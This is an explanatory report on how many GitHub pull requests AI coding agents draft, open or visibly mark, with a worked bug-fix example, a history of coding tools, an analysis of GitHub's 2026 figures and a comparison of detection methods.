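# How much software work do AI coding agents start themselves? The rising share of pull requests opened by agents

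## What does it mean for an agent to open a pull request?

A pull request is a proposal to change the code of a software project. Other people can read it, ask for corrections, and then accept it into the project or close it. Programmers who share a project usually change it this way, and the biggest site where they do so is GitHub. People wrote most pull requests until recently, but coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, now produce many of them. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reported that more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft.

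Readers can easily take that number to mean more than GitHub measured. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported the same statistic under a headline saying "agents start 40% of pull requests", and the headline of Rojas's article says agents open them. Starting, drafting and opening a pull request are different things, since an agent can draft a change when the idea came from a person and a person opened the pull request.

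### One bug, from report to merge

Take a restaurant's booking website. A customer leaves the phone number blank, presses the button, and gets an error page instead of a table.

The site's code is stored in a repository, which GitHub's glossary compares to a project's folder. A repository also keeps the history of every file. The restaurant's manager hears the complaint and writes an issue, which is a note in the repository describing a fault, a task or a question. The code has not changed yet. Ruth, the developer who looks after the site, reads the issue and decides to fix the bug today.

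Ruth creates a branch, a parallel version of the code in which she can work without changing the main version that customers depend on. She finds that the program tries to strip the spaces out of the phone number and crashes when there is no number. She adds a line that skips this step when the box is empty. She also writes an automated test, a few lines of code that submit a booking with no phone number and check that it goes through. The test will run on later changes too, so anyone who brings the bug back will find out quickly. She saves the fix and the test as a commit, a recorded change to one or more files that includes her name, the time and a short message about what she did.

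Then she opens a pull request, asking the project to bring her branch into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the resulting page contains a conversation, the commits, the results of automated checks, and a line-by-line comparison of the old code with the new. For the checks, a server automatically builds the program and runs the tests, including the new one. Programmers call this practice continuous integration.

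Ruth's colleague Tom reviews the pull request by reading the comparison. He can comment on particular lines, request changes or approve. Suppose he notices that the confirmation email also expects a phone number. Ruth adds a second commit, the checks run again, and Tom approves. One of them then merges the pull request, which makes Ruth's changes part of the main version. If Tom had thought the fix was wrong, he could have closed the pull request and left the main version unchanged.

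Whether Ruth needs Tom depends on the project. An administrator can protect the main branch so that GitHub blocks a merge until the required checks pass and the required reviewers approve. Without that rule, Ruth may be able to merge her own work without anyone else reading it.

### What a coding agent adds

An AI tool that completes lines would have helped Ruth mainly with the typing. She begins a line, the tool suggests the rest, and she accepts it or keeps typing. She still has to find the fault, choose the file, run the test and make the commit.

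Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, define a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, and aims to complete a given goal. A surrounding program, the harness, connects the model to the tools and keeps the loop going:

1. The harness sends the model the task, together with a record of everything that has happened so far.
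2. It scans the model's reply for requests to use a tool, such as reading a file or running the tests, and for a sign that the task is complete.
3. It carries out the requests. For sensitive tools it may first ask the person for permission.
4. If the task is not complete, it adds the reply and the tools' results to the record and returns to the first step.

To fix the booking bug, an agent might search the repository for code that handles phone numbers, write a test, run it and get the same crash the customer got, edit the file, and run the test again. Nobody has to tell it which file to open. This works because the tools return feedback, such as error messages, that the agent can use in the next round. The loop ends when the model judges that it has finished. It can be wrong, which is one reason the tests and the review still matter.

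Developers can choose how closely to supervise an agent. Robbes and colleagues write that a developer can approve each action by hand or set the harness to accept every tool call automatically. With the least supervision, the agent takes a bug report and submits a complete pull request. Developers often give this kind of work to a cloud agent, a coding agent that runs on a remote machine without a developer watching and usually returns a pull request.

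### Four acts, and four ways to fix the bug

Ruth's repair involved four separate acts: deciding that the work should be done now, writing it, submitting it, and approving it. The decision initiates the work and is what the word "start" most naturally suggests. In the version above, people did all four. Ruth did the first three, and Tom approved the work.

With an agent, Ruth reads the same issue and types a prompt asking it to fix the booking form, which crashes when the phone number is blank, and to add a test. The agent writes the change. Ruth reads it, perhaps alters a line, and opens the pull request. GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot, handles prompts this way by default. According to GitHub's instructions, it leaves its result on a branch so that the person can review and steer the work before opening a pull request. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* adds that the agent creates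 the branch and writes the commit messages, while the developer chooses when to submit. So the agent does the writing, and people still do the other three acts.

Ruth could also skip the prompt and assign the issue to Copilot, as she might assign it to Tom. Assigning an issue always produces a pull request. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent adds an eyes emoji to the issue, creates a branch with a name beginning "copilot/", and opens a draft pull request linked to the issue. When it finishes, it requests Ruth's review. The agent both writes the code and submits the pull request, but Ruth makes the same decision as when she typed the prompt, which is to get a bug she read about fixed.

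In the last version, the customer never complains and there is no issue to read. The booking site sends its crashes to Sentry, a company whose software monitors other programs for errors, and the crash starts Sentry's debugging agent, Seer. According to Sentry's documentation, Seer looks for the cause, identifies a solution, generates the code and can then open a pull request. Sentry's *Build an automated debugging workflow with Seer* explains that the agent can also pass its analysis to another coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor. Ruth learns about the bug from the pull request with the proposed fix. Sentry's product page, *Seer*, advertises an error at 2am and a pull request waiting by the time the developer opens her laptop.

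Nobody asked for that fix, but someone had decided to allow fixes like it. Sentry's *Will Seer create PRs automatically* explains that the agent opens pull requests by itself only if someone has switched on automation for the project. That person also sets the minimum score an error must reach and chooses whether Seer stops after finding the cause, writes code, or also submits it. Otherwise, a human has to click a button for each fix. Ruth may have chosen these settings months ago, making a standing decision about a whole class of errors without knowing that this one existed. Schedules and other events can start an agent under the same kind of decision. How much of the initiation to credit to the person who wrote the rule is partly a matter of definition, but writing the rule clearly differs from picking the job.

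Approval is similarly complicated, because the account that merges a pull request need not belong to whoever judged the work acceptable. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests that involved coding agents and found 54 that an automated account had merged. A human had already reviewed 33 of those, and the automation only carried out the merge. For the other 21, the logs do not show whether a person had arranged the merge in advance or no person had authorised it.

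### Three kinds of agent pull request

Published counts rest on three different properties of a pull request, and each needs its own name.

A pull request is *agent-drafted* if its first draft came from an agent that GitHub detected, whoever submitted it. GitHub's 2026 measure, the basis of the 40% figure, counts agent-drafted pull requests, not lines of code. Rojas notes that GitHub treats detected use as a minimum. Ruth could rewrite most of the agent's code before Tom sees it, and the pull request would still be agent-drafted. A researcher could not easily correct for this afterwards because, as *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) points out, pull requests carry no explicit record of how people and agents divided the work.

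A pull request is *agent-opened* if an agent submitted it, whichever account it used. GitHub lets an application act on a user's behalf and displays the action as the user's, performed through that application. An agent with access to a developer's account can therefore open a pull request that appears under the developer's name.

*Agent-marked* means that the pull request carries a public trace of an agent. The trace may be a bot account, a branch name prefix such as "copilot/", or a signature naming the agent as co-author. Outside observers mostly have to rely on these marks. Amplifying's *Methodology*, which explains a public index of coding agents, calls every count in the index a floor, since teams can switch the marks off and some agents leave none. If Ruth disables the signature, outsiders can't distinguish the fix she prompted from one she typed herself. Milanese and colleagues label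 pull requests with no detectable trace "human-authored", but caution that this group is primarily, not exclusively, human work.

The table shows how the three terms apply to the booking bug if GitHub detects every agent and each agent leaves a public mark.

| | By hand | Prompt | Assigned issue | Error alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on the work | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth | Nobody for this bug; Ruth set the rule |
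| Writes it | Ruth | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Submits it | Ruth | Ruth | Agent | Agent |
| Approves it | Tom | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| Agent-drafted? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent-opened? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent-marked? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Counts of agent-drafted and agent-marked pull requests include all three fixes, whether the agent started from a prompt, an assigned issue or an error alert. A count of agent-opened pull requests excludes the prompted fix, but it still combines the bug that Ruth chose to assign to the agent with the bug from the alert, which she had never heard of. The agent-drafted share could therefore rise a lot while people still chose every task, or stay flat while alerts replaced people as the usual trigger.

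Chung and Hassan usefully distinguish the "initiator" of a pull request from its approver, but they define the initiator as whoever made the first commit, so the label can mislead. If Ruth assigns an issue to Copilot and Copilot makes the first commit, they count the pull request as agent-initiated, even though fixing the bug was Ruth's idea.

### Why forecasters watch the share

The share is still an attractive measure for forecasting how far people will delegate software work. Unlike a benchmark score, which shows what a model can do on a fixed set of test tasks, the share comes from projects that people are actually running, and it changes only when they change how they work. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* tracks agent-marked pull requests on public GitHub by the day and by the week, so a forecaster can predict the level on a given date and later check whether the forecast was right.

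Pull requests are also a more consistent unit than commits because they correspond more closely to tasks. Amplifying found that Jules, Google's coding agent, averages about 3.4 commits per pull request and the Copilot agent about 2, while Replit Agent saves a checkpoint after every prompt. Counting commits would make some agents look busier only because they save more often.

A pull request is a very loose measure of the worth of the task. Ruth's extra line for the blank phone number counts as one pull request, and so would a new payment system. A proposal that Tom closes as useless adds as much to the agent-drafted share as one that he merges. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that GitHub's figures count activity on the platform and don't measure the quality or usefulness of the software. Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI division, said at the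 conference where GitHub presented the numbers, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters." Agents make pull requests easy to produce, so some of the growth may be proposals that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and the share doesn't show how many of those were useful.

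## How did coding tools go from completing lines to submitting whole changes?

Programs were opening pull requests years before language models could write the code in them. Most software relies on dependencies, which are packages of code that other people maintain. New versions come out often, some of them to close security holes, and busy developers put off installing them. A dependency bot follows a fixed rule and opens a pull request to update the project whenever a new version appears. Two widely used bots were first released in 2017, Renovate in January and Dependabot in May, according to *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022).

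If the restaurant's booking site used Dependabot, Ruth would add a short configuration file to the repository that sets how often the bot looks for updates and how many pull requests it may open. After that, the bot chooses each update, makes the change and submits it. Ruth or Tom decides whether to merge it and fixes anything the new version breaks. The changes can be tiny. According to GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged* (2019), the millionth merged pull request updated one library on a personal blog from version 0.2.1 to 0.2.7.

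Developers had mixed feelings about this help. An earlier study cited by He and colleagues found that developers merged only 32% of the pull requests from a bot called Greenkeeper. They worried that the updates would break their code, and they got tired of the notifications. Developers received Dependabot more warmly, but it had opened a median of 204 pull requests per project in the 1,823 projects that He and colleagues examined. Maintainers tended to change its settings so that it would send fewer, and 11.3% of the projects switched to an alternative.

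### From the next line to a conversation

In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot that suggested whole lines or entire functions as the developer typed (GitHub, 2021). It ran on a model called Codex, a name OpenAI later reused for a coding agent. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), which introduced the AIDev dataset of agents' pull requests, describes the human role at this stage as choosing or ignoring suggestions in real time. Developers still did the rest of the work, from finding the fault to opening the pull request.

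In 2023 GitHub put a chat assistant inside the code editor, at first as a limited test for business customers (GitHub, 2023). SiliconANGLE's *GitHub Copilot Chat launches into general availability* (2023) dates the full release to 29 December. Ruth could now describe the crash in English and get back a corrected function, or an explanation of the old one. But she had to say what she wanted, check the answer and fit it into the project.

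She also still had a lot of clerical work to do. According to GitHub, a developer using an assistant in the editor still has to create the branch, write the commit messages, push the changes (upload them to the shared repository), open the pull request, write its description, get a review, then go back to the editor and repeat. GitHub is promoting its cloud agent here, but the list is fair. It also says these steps may be hard to justify for simple or routine issues.

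Completion remained widely used for longer than the announcements might suggest. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, calls its completion feature Tab. Truell reported in *The third era of AI software development* (Cursor, February 2026) that the company had about 2.5 times as many Tab users as agent users in March 2025, and that less than a year later it had twice as many agent users as Tab users.

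### Agents that could run what they wrote

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described an agent with a command line, a code editor and a web browser, all on an isolated machine. Given only a link to a GitHub issue, Devin would set up the project and look for the relevant code. Cognition tested it on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, and it resolved 13.86% of them. The previous best unassisted result was 1.96%. Those scores are now out of date, but at Devin's rate a developer who handed over similar bugs in 2024 would have had to fix about six in seven herself.

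The next agents ran on the developer's own computer. Anthropic released Claude Code, which works in a terminal (a window for typing commands), as a limited preview on 24 February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes a tool that can search code, edit files, write and run tests, and commit and push the result, while "keeping you in the loop at every step". In Anthropic's early testing, it finished in a single pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Ruth would still choose the task, stay nearby to answer the agent's requests for permission, and decide when the work was ready for Tom.

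Cloud agents let a developer describe a task, do something else, and come back to a finished change. Four companies released one within eleven days in May 2025. Cursor announced a preview on 10 May and said its own staff used the agent for small fixes, investigations and first drafts of medium-sized pull requests (*Simplified Pricing, Background Agent and Refreshed Inline Edit*, 2025). OpenAI followed with Codex on 16 May (*Introducing Codex*, 2025). GitHub released a preview of the Copilot coding agent, since renamed Copilot cloud agent, on 19 May (GitHub, 2025). A day later, Google opened its agent Jules to everyone (Korevec, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*, 2025).

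The companies made different choices about who should open the pull request. Codex left its changes in its own workspace, and the user reviewed them before opening a pull request. Copilot opened a draft pull request for every task. Google advertised at launch that Jules opened pull requests, but according to Google's *Changelog* (2025), the option to open one directly from its interface arrived only on 4 August. On 31 March 2026, GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced an option for Copilot to stop at a branch instead of opening a pull request.

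An agent that can write a change and push a branch needs only one more command to open a pull request, and the product's designers decide whether it does. GitHub's change to Copilot could therefore lower the number of pull requests it opens even if developers delegated as much work as before.

### One run of a cloud agent

Suppose Ruth assigns the phone-number bug to Copilot. The agent receives the issue's title and description, the comments so far, and any extra instructions she types. GitHub warns that the agent won't see comments added to the issue after that. If the manager comments an hour later that tourists often have no local number, Ruth has to repeat this in the pull request.

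GitHub starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a server, and copies the repository onto it. The agent sets up the software that the booking site needs, searches for the code that handles phone numbers, and reads any instructions the project keeps for agents. Ruth can follow its reasoning in a session log. For a bigger job, she might start from a prompt instead and ask for a plan, which she could correct before the agent wrote any code. Jules shows its plan by default before making changes, and users can edit it.

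The agent then adds the check for an empty box, writes a test, and runs the project's tests and its linter, a program that flags untidy or suspicious code. If something fails, it tries again. As it works, it pushes commits to the draft pull request and updates the description, so Tom can look at the half-finished fix. By default, GitHub lets the agent push only to branches it created, so it can't change the main version or Ruth's own branches. A session can last at most 59 minutes, and the agent can open only one pull request per task.

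When the agent finishes working on the fix, it requests Ruth's review, and GitHub notifies her. The agent has run the tests on its own machine, but the project's automated checks may not have run on the pull request yet. Those checks can have access to passwords and other secrets, which a malicious or careless change could expose. GitHub therefore requires a person to look over the change and click a button before the checks run, unless the project has turned this precaution off.

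Ruth notices that the confirmation email also expects a phone number. She mentions @copilot in a comment, and the agent starts a new session and pushes another commit to the same branch. At launch, the agent responded to review comments automatically. In August 2025, GitHub restricted it to comments that mention @copilot and come from someone with permission to change the repository, because developers wanted to leave notes for each other without the agent treating them as commands (*Copilot coding agent*, 2025).

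If the project requires an approving review, Ruth can't give it, because GitHub doesn't let her approve work she requested. Tom still has to read the change. Together they have written an issue, clicked a button, made one comment and done a review, without editing any code.

### What made this possible

Better models explain much of the change. Truell attributes the shift at Cursor to agents that could hold more context, use more tools and carry out longer sequences of actions. Training changed as well. OpenAI trained the model behind the first version of Codex on real software tasks using reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. OpenAI wanted the model to write code that resembled what people write and what reviewers prefer in a pull request, and to keep running the tests until they passed. In May 2025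 a Codex task typically took between 1 and 30 minutes. By February 2026 Truell was describing cloud agents that worked for hours. Both figures come from companies selling the products, but an increase is what one would expect.

Longer runs would be of little use without tools, since an agent has to run its code to find its own mistakes. When the agent corrects them itself, Ruth has fewer left to fix.

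Giving a model a command line is risky, though. A developer can watch a terminal agent and refuse a command that would delete files. Nobody is watching a cloud agent, so the machine it runs on has to limit the damage. OpenAI at first cut Codex off from the internet while it worked, then began letting users turn on access in June 2025. GitHub restricted Copilot to trusted sites and let developers edit the list. Running agents on separate machines also lets developers use many at once, whereas agents on a laptop have to share its memory and processor.

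Projects seem to have adapted. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), its annual report on site activity, counted 1.9 million repositories containing a Dockerfile, up from 875,000 a year before. A Dockerfile is a recipe for building an isolated environment for running a program. GitHub thinks the need to isolate agents and language models probably drove the growth, though people use Dockerfiles for many other reasons. An environment built by a machine also has to be more reliable than one a person looks after. Truell notes that a developer can work around a flaky test, one that sometimes fails for no good reason, but the same test can interrupt every agent run.

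A fresh machine also knows nothing about a project's habits. Ruth might tell a new colleague over coffee which command runs the booking tests. For an agent she can put this in a text file called AGENTS.md, which stays in the repository with the code. OpenAI's instructions to Codex at launch spelled out how to use such files:

- A file applies to the folder that contains it and to everything inside that folder.
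- If two files conflict, the one deeper in the folders wins.
- A direct instruction from the user overrides both.
- If a file lists checks, the agent must run them all after its last edit, even for a change to the documentation.

Jules began reading AGENTS.md files in June 2025, so a project could use one set of instructions for rival products. The files help but are probably not essential, since OpenAI reported strong results on its coding tests without them. They let a developer do some of the supervision earlier, by writing a rule down once instead of raising it in every review.

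### Rule-based bots and agents in one ranking

The older bots were still submitting far more pull requests in early 2026. *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (Tianzhou, 2026) used a public archive of GitHub activity to rank bot accounts by the pull requests they opened between 9 February and 10 March.

| Account | Kind | Pull requests opened in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Rule-based | About 403,000 |
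| Pull | Rule-based | About 272,000 |
| Renovate | Rule-based | About 120,000 |
| Copilot | Coding agent | 88,943 |
| Devin | Coding agent | 2,847 |
| Jules | Coding agent | 2,550 |

Dependabot opened about four and a half times as many pull requests as Copilot, and AI tools accounted for only 9 to 10% of all those from bots. The ranking doesn't measure how much code agents were writing because, as Tianzhou warns, it covers only bot accounts. It does show that large numbers of automatic pull requests are not new and don't require a language model.

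Reviewing a pull request is a different job when no fixed rule determines its content. With a Dependabot pull request, the reviewer mainly needs to know whether the new version will break anything. Many projects receive exactly the same update, so test results from other projects may help answer this. Dependabot can display them as a compatibility score, the percentage of automated test runs that passed when other projects made the same switch. A study by He and colleagues found that these scores were too scarce to reassure developers much, but the idea is sound. It can't work for Copilot's fix to the booking form, because no other project has received that change. Tom has to decide whether the code is correct and also whether the agent understood the problem. Given the description "The form crashes when the phone number is blank", one agent might accept blank numbers and another might make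 the number compulsory. Both changes would stop the crash, but the second would prevent the customer who complained from booking without a phone number.

*Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026), a study of the projects around the research platform Galaxy, found that developers merged 68.6% of Dependabot's pull requests and 88.7% of those that people wrote. In both groups, the merged pull requests took a median of roughly seven or eight hours. The study covers one community and only 790 Dependabot pull requests, but it suggests that maintainers don't accept a change just because it is small and follows a rule.

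Copilot could write a much wider range of changes than Dependabot, but at launch, unlike Dependabot, it started work only when a developer gave it a task. With later products, such as Cursor Automations and Claude Code Routines, a schedule or an event can start the agent instead.

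## How large is the share of pull requests drafted by agents, and how fast has it grown?

The number of pull requests that GitHub attributed to coding agents rose from about 4 million in September 2025 to 110 million in September 2026. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, gave the first figure in April 2026, along with a count of over 17 million for March, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI Agents Arrive, GitHub Is "Swamped"* (2026), which relayed an article in The Information. The September 2026 figure comes from GitHub's 2026 Octoverse report, published on 28 October. Citing that report, EconoTimes said agents drafted 17% of all pull requests in March and more than 40% in September.

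Dividing the agents' count by their share gives the total number of pull requests, and subtracting the agents' count leaves all the others.

| Month | From agents | Agents' share | Implied total | Implied others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 4 million | Not reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| March 2026 | About 17 million | 17% | About 100 million | About 83 million |
| September 2026 | 110 million | Over 40% | Under 275 million | Under 165 million |

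Agents' share of pull requests in September 2025 was probably below a tenth. GitHub counted an average of 43.2 million merged pull requests a month in its 2025 Octoverse report. A pull request must be opened before it can be merged, so at least that many were presumably opened each month, and 4 million agent pull requests would have been at most about 9% of the total.

### What GitHub counted

Rojas reports that the 40% figure for agent-drafted pull requests is a minimum, because GitHub may not detect every agent. The share of finished code that came from agents could still be lower than 40%, since developers may rewrite the drafts.

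According to Rojas, about 87% of agent-drafted pull requests changed more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent, so most of the drafts aren't one-line corrections. But the number of files changed is weak evidence of size. Ruth's fix would count as a change to more than one file if she kept the new test in a separate file from the booking form, even though she added only a few lines to each.

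GitHub's activity totals generally include both public and private repositories, as EconoTimes notes. Companies usually keep their code in private repositories, where outsiders can't count pull requests. Trackers that cover only public projects have found lower shares. Amplifying reported 21% at the end of October 2026, and AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found 10% in May in a set of one million repositories.

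The earlier counts may use a slightly different definition from Octoverse. Wallstreetcn describes the 4 million and 17 million as pull requests "initiated by AI Agents". The media company Every describes the 17 million as "created by agents" in the notes to its podcast interview with Daigle. Either phrase could mean all pull requests that agents drafted, or only those that agents also submitted.

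EconoTimes reports that the 110 million in September 2026 was roughly six times the March number, which implies about 18 million in March, close to Daigle's figure. The September 2025 count has no such cross-check, so the sixfold rise from March to September 2026 is better supported than the 27-fold rise over the whole year.

### When the growth sped up

Taken at face value, the counts show that growth sped up. The agents' monthly total of pull requests doubled about every 2.9 months between September 2025 and March 2026, and about every 2.2 months between March and September. The share rose more slowly than the count, from 17% to a little over 40%, because the total number of pull requests was rising too. The share also can't exceed 100%, which limits how far its growth can be extrapolated.

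In *An update on GitHub availability*, published in April 2026, GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, wrote that work with agents had "accelerated sharply" since the second half of December 2025 (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's Octoverse report then described another increase around June. According to EconoTimes, GitHub linked the June increase to better models, a wider choice of agent tools and workflows, and more use of agents that run in the cloud, but didn't single out one cause.

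If models and cloud agents both improve in the same month, it would be hard to tell which improvement produced the extra pull requests. A better model makes it worth handing over a task that an older model would have got wrong. Running the agent in the cloud lets a developer hand over five such tasks at once.

Mario Rodriguez of GitHub gave a similar account to the newsletter Turing Post. He said more individual developers had begun using newer models with stronger agent abilities, and that automation had also increased. Automation matters for who starts the work, because an automated agent can open many pull requests after a person makes a single decision. Rodriguez didn't say how much of the growth came from automation.

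Part of the rise may have little to do with useful work. Wallstreetcn reports that companies including Meta have held "tokenmaxxing" contests, in which engineers compete to have AI generate the most code in the shortest time. Such contests could produce many pull requests for software nobody needs, but there is no estimate of how many.

The share could also have risen because GitHub got better at recognising agents. If it learned to detect a popular tool in May, the share would jump even if developers worked just as they had in April. But better detection would only reclassify pull requests without adding to the load on GitHub's servers, and that load has clearly grown. In October 2025 the company began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its current scale.

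GitHub still didn't add capacity fast enough. On 17 August, it had an outage lasting 7 hours and 47 minutes after traffic reached a new peak and a component in one of its data centres failed to keep up, according to its report *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). GitHub is unlikely to have made up the traffic, and it apologised for failing to scale in time, but it sells coding agents and so has some reason to blame its outages on their popularity.

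### The other pull requests probably grew too

GitHub's numbers suggest that pull requests without a detected agent have also become more common, so agents' share may not simply reflect work that people used to submit themselves.

In March, about 83 million pull requests were not drafted by agents. For September, we can calculate only a maximum. If agents had drafted exactly 40% of pull requests, the total would have been 275 million, including 165 million not drafted by agents, almost twice as many as in March. The agents' share was higher than 40%, so the actual number not drafted by agents was below 165 million.

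The number of pull requests in which GitHub detected no agent is very unlikely to have been as low as 83 million. Agents would then have accounted for 57% of all pull requests, and GitHub would hardly have described that as "more than 40%". If the agents' share was below half, the other pull requests numbered over 110 million, about a third more than in March. On those assumptions, detected agents account for between 53% and 78% of the growth in pull requests over the six months.

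The March share of 17% is rounded. If the exact share were 16.6% or 17.4%, the March total would shift by a few million, which is too little to change the conclusion.

Comparing figures from different GitHub publications is riskier than comparing March and September in Octoverse, where both shares come from the same report. The chart in the April post showed merged pull requests peaking at 90 million a month, and the chart in the August post showed about 130 million. With roughly 100 million pull requests in March and as many as 275 million in September, developers would have gone from merging about nine in ten to merging about half. That might be true, but GitHub hasn't always counted the same way. Daigle said in April that yearly commits had passed 1 billion for the first time in 2025, while the new Octoverse, according to Rojas, puts commits at 12.9 billion for the year to September 2025.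 A difference of a few months can't explain a thirteenfold gap, so GitHub must have changed what it counts as a commit or which commits it includes. It could have changed how it counts pull requests as well.

### More human work, or agents that GitHub missed?

There are two obvious ways to explain the growth in the other pull requests. People may be submitting more of their own work, or agents may be drafting many pull requests that GitHub doesn't recognise as theirs. (Rule-based bots such as Dependabot are in this group too, but the three busiest opened only about 800,000 pull requests a month in public repositories early in 2026.)

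Daigle's comments give some support to the idea that people are doing more. He credited the growth on GitHub to both agents and human developers, and said AI tools were attracting many people with little background in programming. Every's notes mention legal, sales and marketing staff who now build apps. GitHub's charts also show people and agents creating more repositories, up from about 20 million a month in the spring to about 24 million in August. More people working on more projects would submit more pull requests.

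However, the number of people has probably not grown nearly fast enough to explain the rise in the other pull requests, which grew by between a third and nearly 100% over six months. GitHub counted more than 180 million developers in its 2025 report, of whom over 36 million had joined in the past year. That is growth of about 25% a year, or 12% in six months. Unless sign-ups sped up enormously in 2026, each person would have had to submit many more changes than before.

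The newcomers also fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. A lawyer who has never programmed and now builds an app very likely has an agent write it. If her pull request shows no sign of an agent, GitHub most likely failed to detect the agent.

Louis Abraham found more direct evidence of hidden agents in the wording of pull requests. According to his summary, which hrbrmstr (2026) quoted on Mastodon in August, he sorted GitHub pull requests since 2025 into eight groups, putting texts together if they used words in similar proportions. One group appeared only in 2026 and made up 45% of all "human-attributed" pull requests in the latest month. Abraham wrote that its most typical words would look familiar to anyone who uses coding agents.

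If 45% of GitHub's 165 million other pull requests had an agent's vocabulary, that would be about 74 million. The remaining 91 million would be only slightly more than the total for March. Undetected agents would then account for almost all the growth in these other pull requests, and the true share of pull requests drafted by agents in September would be about two-thirds.

That is a rough upper estimate. Abraham and GitHub may distinguish human from agent pull requests differently, so some of the ones he found may already be among GitHub's 110 million. The March total must also have included pull requests from agents that GitHub missed. And vocabulary can show who probably wrote the description, but it doesn't show who wrote the code. Ruth could fix the booking form by hand and ask an agent to write the description, or she could have picked up some of the phrases that agents use.

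Undetected agents still seem the better explanation for most of the growth, since it is hard to see how people could have submitted so much more of their own work in six months. If people are writing more, agents are adding to human work and not just replacing it. If GitHub is failing to detect some agents, the 40% figure understates how much of the drafting developers have handed over. Under either explanation, we still wouldn't know how many of the tasks people chose.

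### How unevenly projects use agents

The share of pull requests drafted by agents doesn't show how many projects use agents, or how much a typical project uses them. Robbes and colleagues searched their sample of 128,018 GitHub projects for traces left by agents and estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. Adoption was quick, since these tools emerged as a category only in the first half of 2025.

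That result and GitHub's 17% for March can both be right, because they measure different things. The first is a share of projects, which counts each project once, whether it uses an agent every hour or has used one a few times. GitHub's figure is a share of pull requests, so the projects that submit the most have the most weight.

Suppose ten small businesses in Ruth's town each have a website with its own developer, and each site normally gets ten pull requests a month. In one scenario, five of the developers each let an agent draft one pull request and write the other nine by hand. In another, nine of the developers don't use agents, and the tenth has an agent draft all the pull requests for her site, which gets 90 that month.

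| | Projects using an agent | Pull requests drafted by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers try an agent once | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| One developer uses an agent for everything | 1 of 10 (10%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |

The share of projects shows how many teams have tried agents, while the share of pull requests shows how many of the changes waiting for review came from agents. One can also change without the other. In the second version, if the developer doubled her agent's output next month, the share of pull requests would rise to two-thirds even if no new project started using an agent.

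Real projects seem to include both light and heavy users of agents. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools* found a median of only one or two agent pull requests per repository over three months, so at least half of the repositories had hardly used their agents. Yet the average in the smallest teams was 50.2 agent pull requests.

The study attributes that average to outliers, a few repositories with extremely high counts. If 99 small teams each had one agent pull request and the hundredth had 4,921, the average would be 50.2, although no team had a count near that. A developer who read that small teams average 50 agent pull requests in three months might think she was far behind, even if she used her agent about as much as most people do.

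This also limits what we can conclude from the rise to 110 million. The increase could come from many projects each adding a few agent pull requests, which would mean that delegating to agents had become an ordinary habit. It could also come from a small number of heavy users adding millions between them. In that case, most developers would be working much as before, and the share would depend on those few users, who could switch tools or run out of money for them at short notice.

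In Octoverse, GitHub compared repositories created during the year with and without an agent configuration file, such as AGENTS.md. According to EconoTimes, those with such a file averaged eight times as many commits as those without one, which suggests heavy agent use in some repositories.

The file probably explains little of that difference, and GitHub doesn't claim otherwise. People have reason to write instructions for an agent when they expect to work on a project for months, but they create many repositories for a school exercise or a weekend experiment and soon abandon them. Because the eightfold figure compares averages, a few repositories in which agents commit constantly could also account for much of it.

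## How are agents' pull requests detected, and why do the counts disagree?

People outside GitHub count agents' pull requests by searching public repositories for marks that agents leave. Suppose the repository for Ruth's booking site is public and she prompts Claude Code to fix the phone-number bug. The pull request appears under her name, but her commit messages may end with the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude", and the description may say that Claude Code generated it. If she assigns the bug to Copilot instead, the pull request comes from Copilot's account. A search for any one of these marks would find only one of the two fixes.

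### Where the marks are and how they fail

An agent's own account is the most reliable sign of its work, because the vendor controls the account. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, checked samples of commits by hand and found no errors among those that matched a bot account. But several popular agents rarely use one. According to Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from their own accounts, while Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor open them under the developer's. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 Claude Code commits by searching for its account address, only 3.3% of the 850,157 they found when they also searched commit messages.

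Branch names are weaker evidence, since anyone can choose one. A developer fixing how a text cursor blinks might name her branch "cursor/blink". Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, started with 4.56 million pull requests that showed some sign of an agent. They then required either a signature in the text or a vendor-controlled account, which left 2.83 million. Nearly all the pull requests they dropped had only a branch prefix as evidence of an agent.

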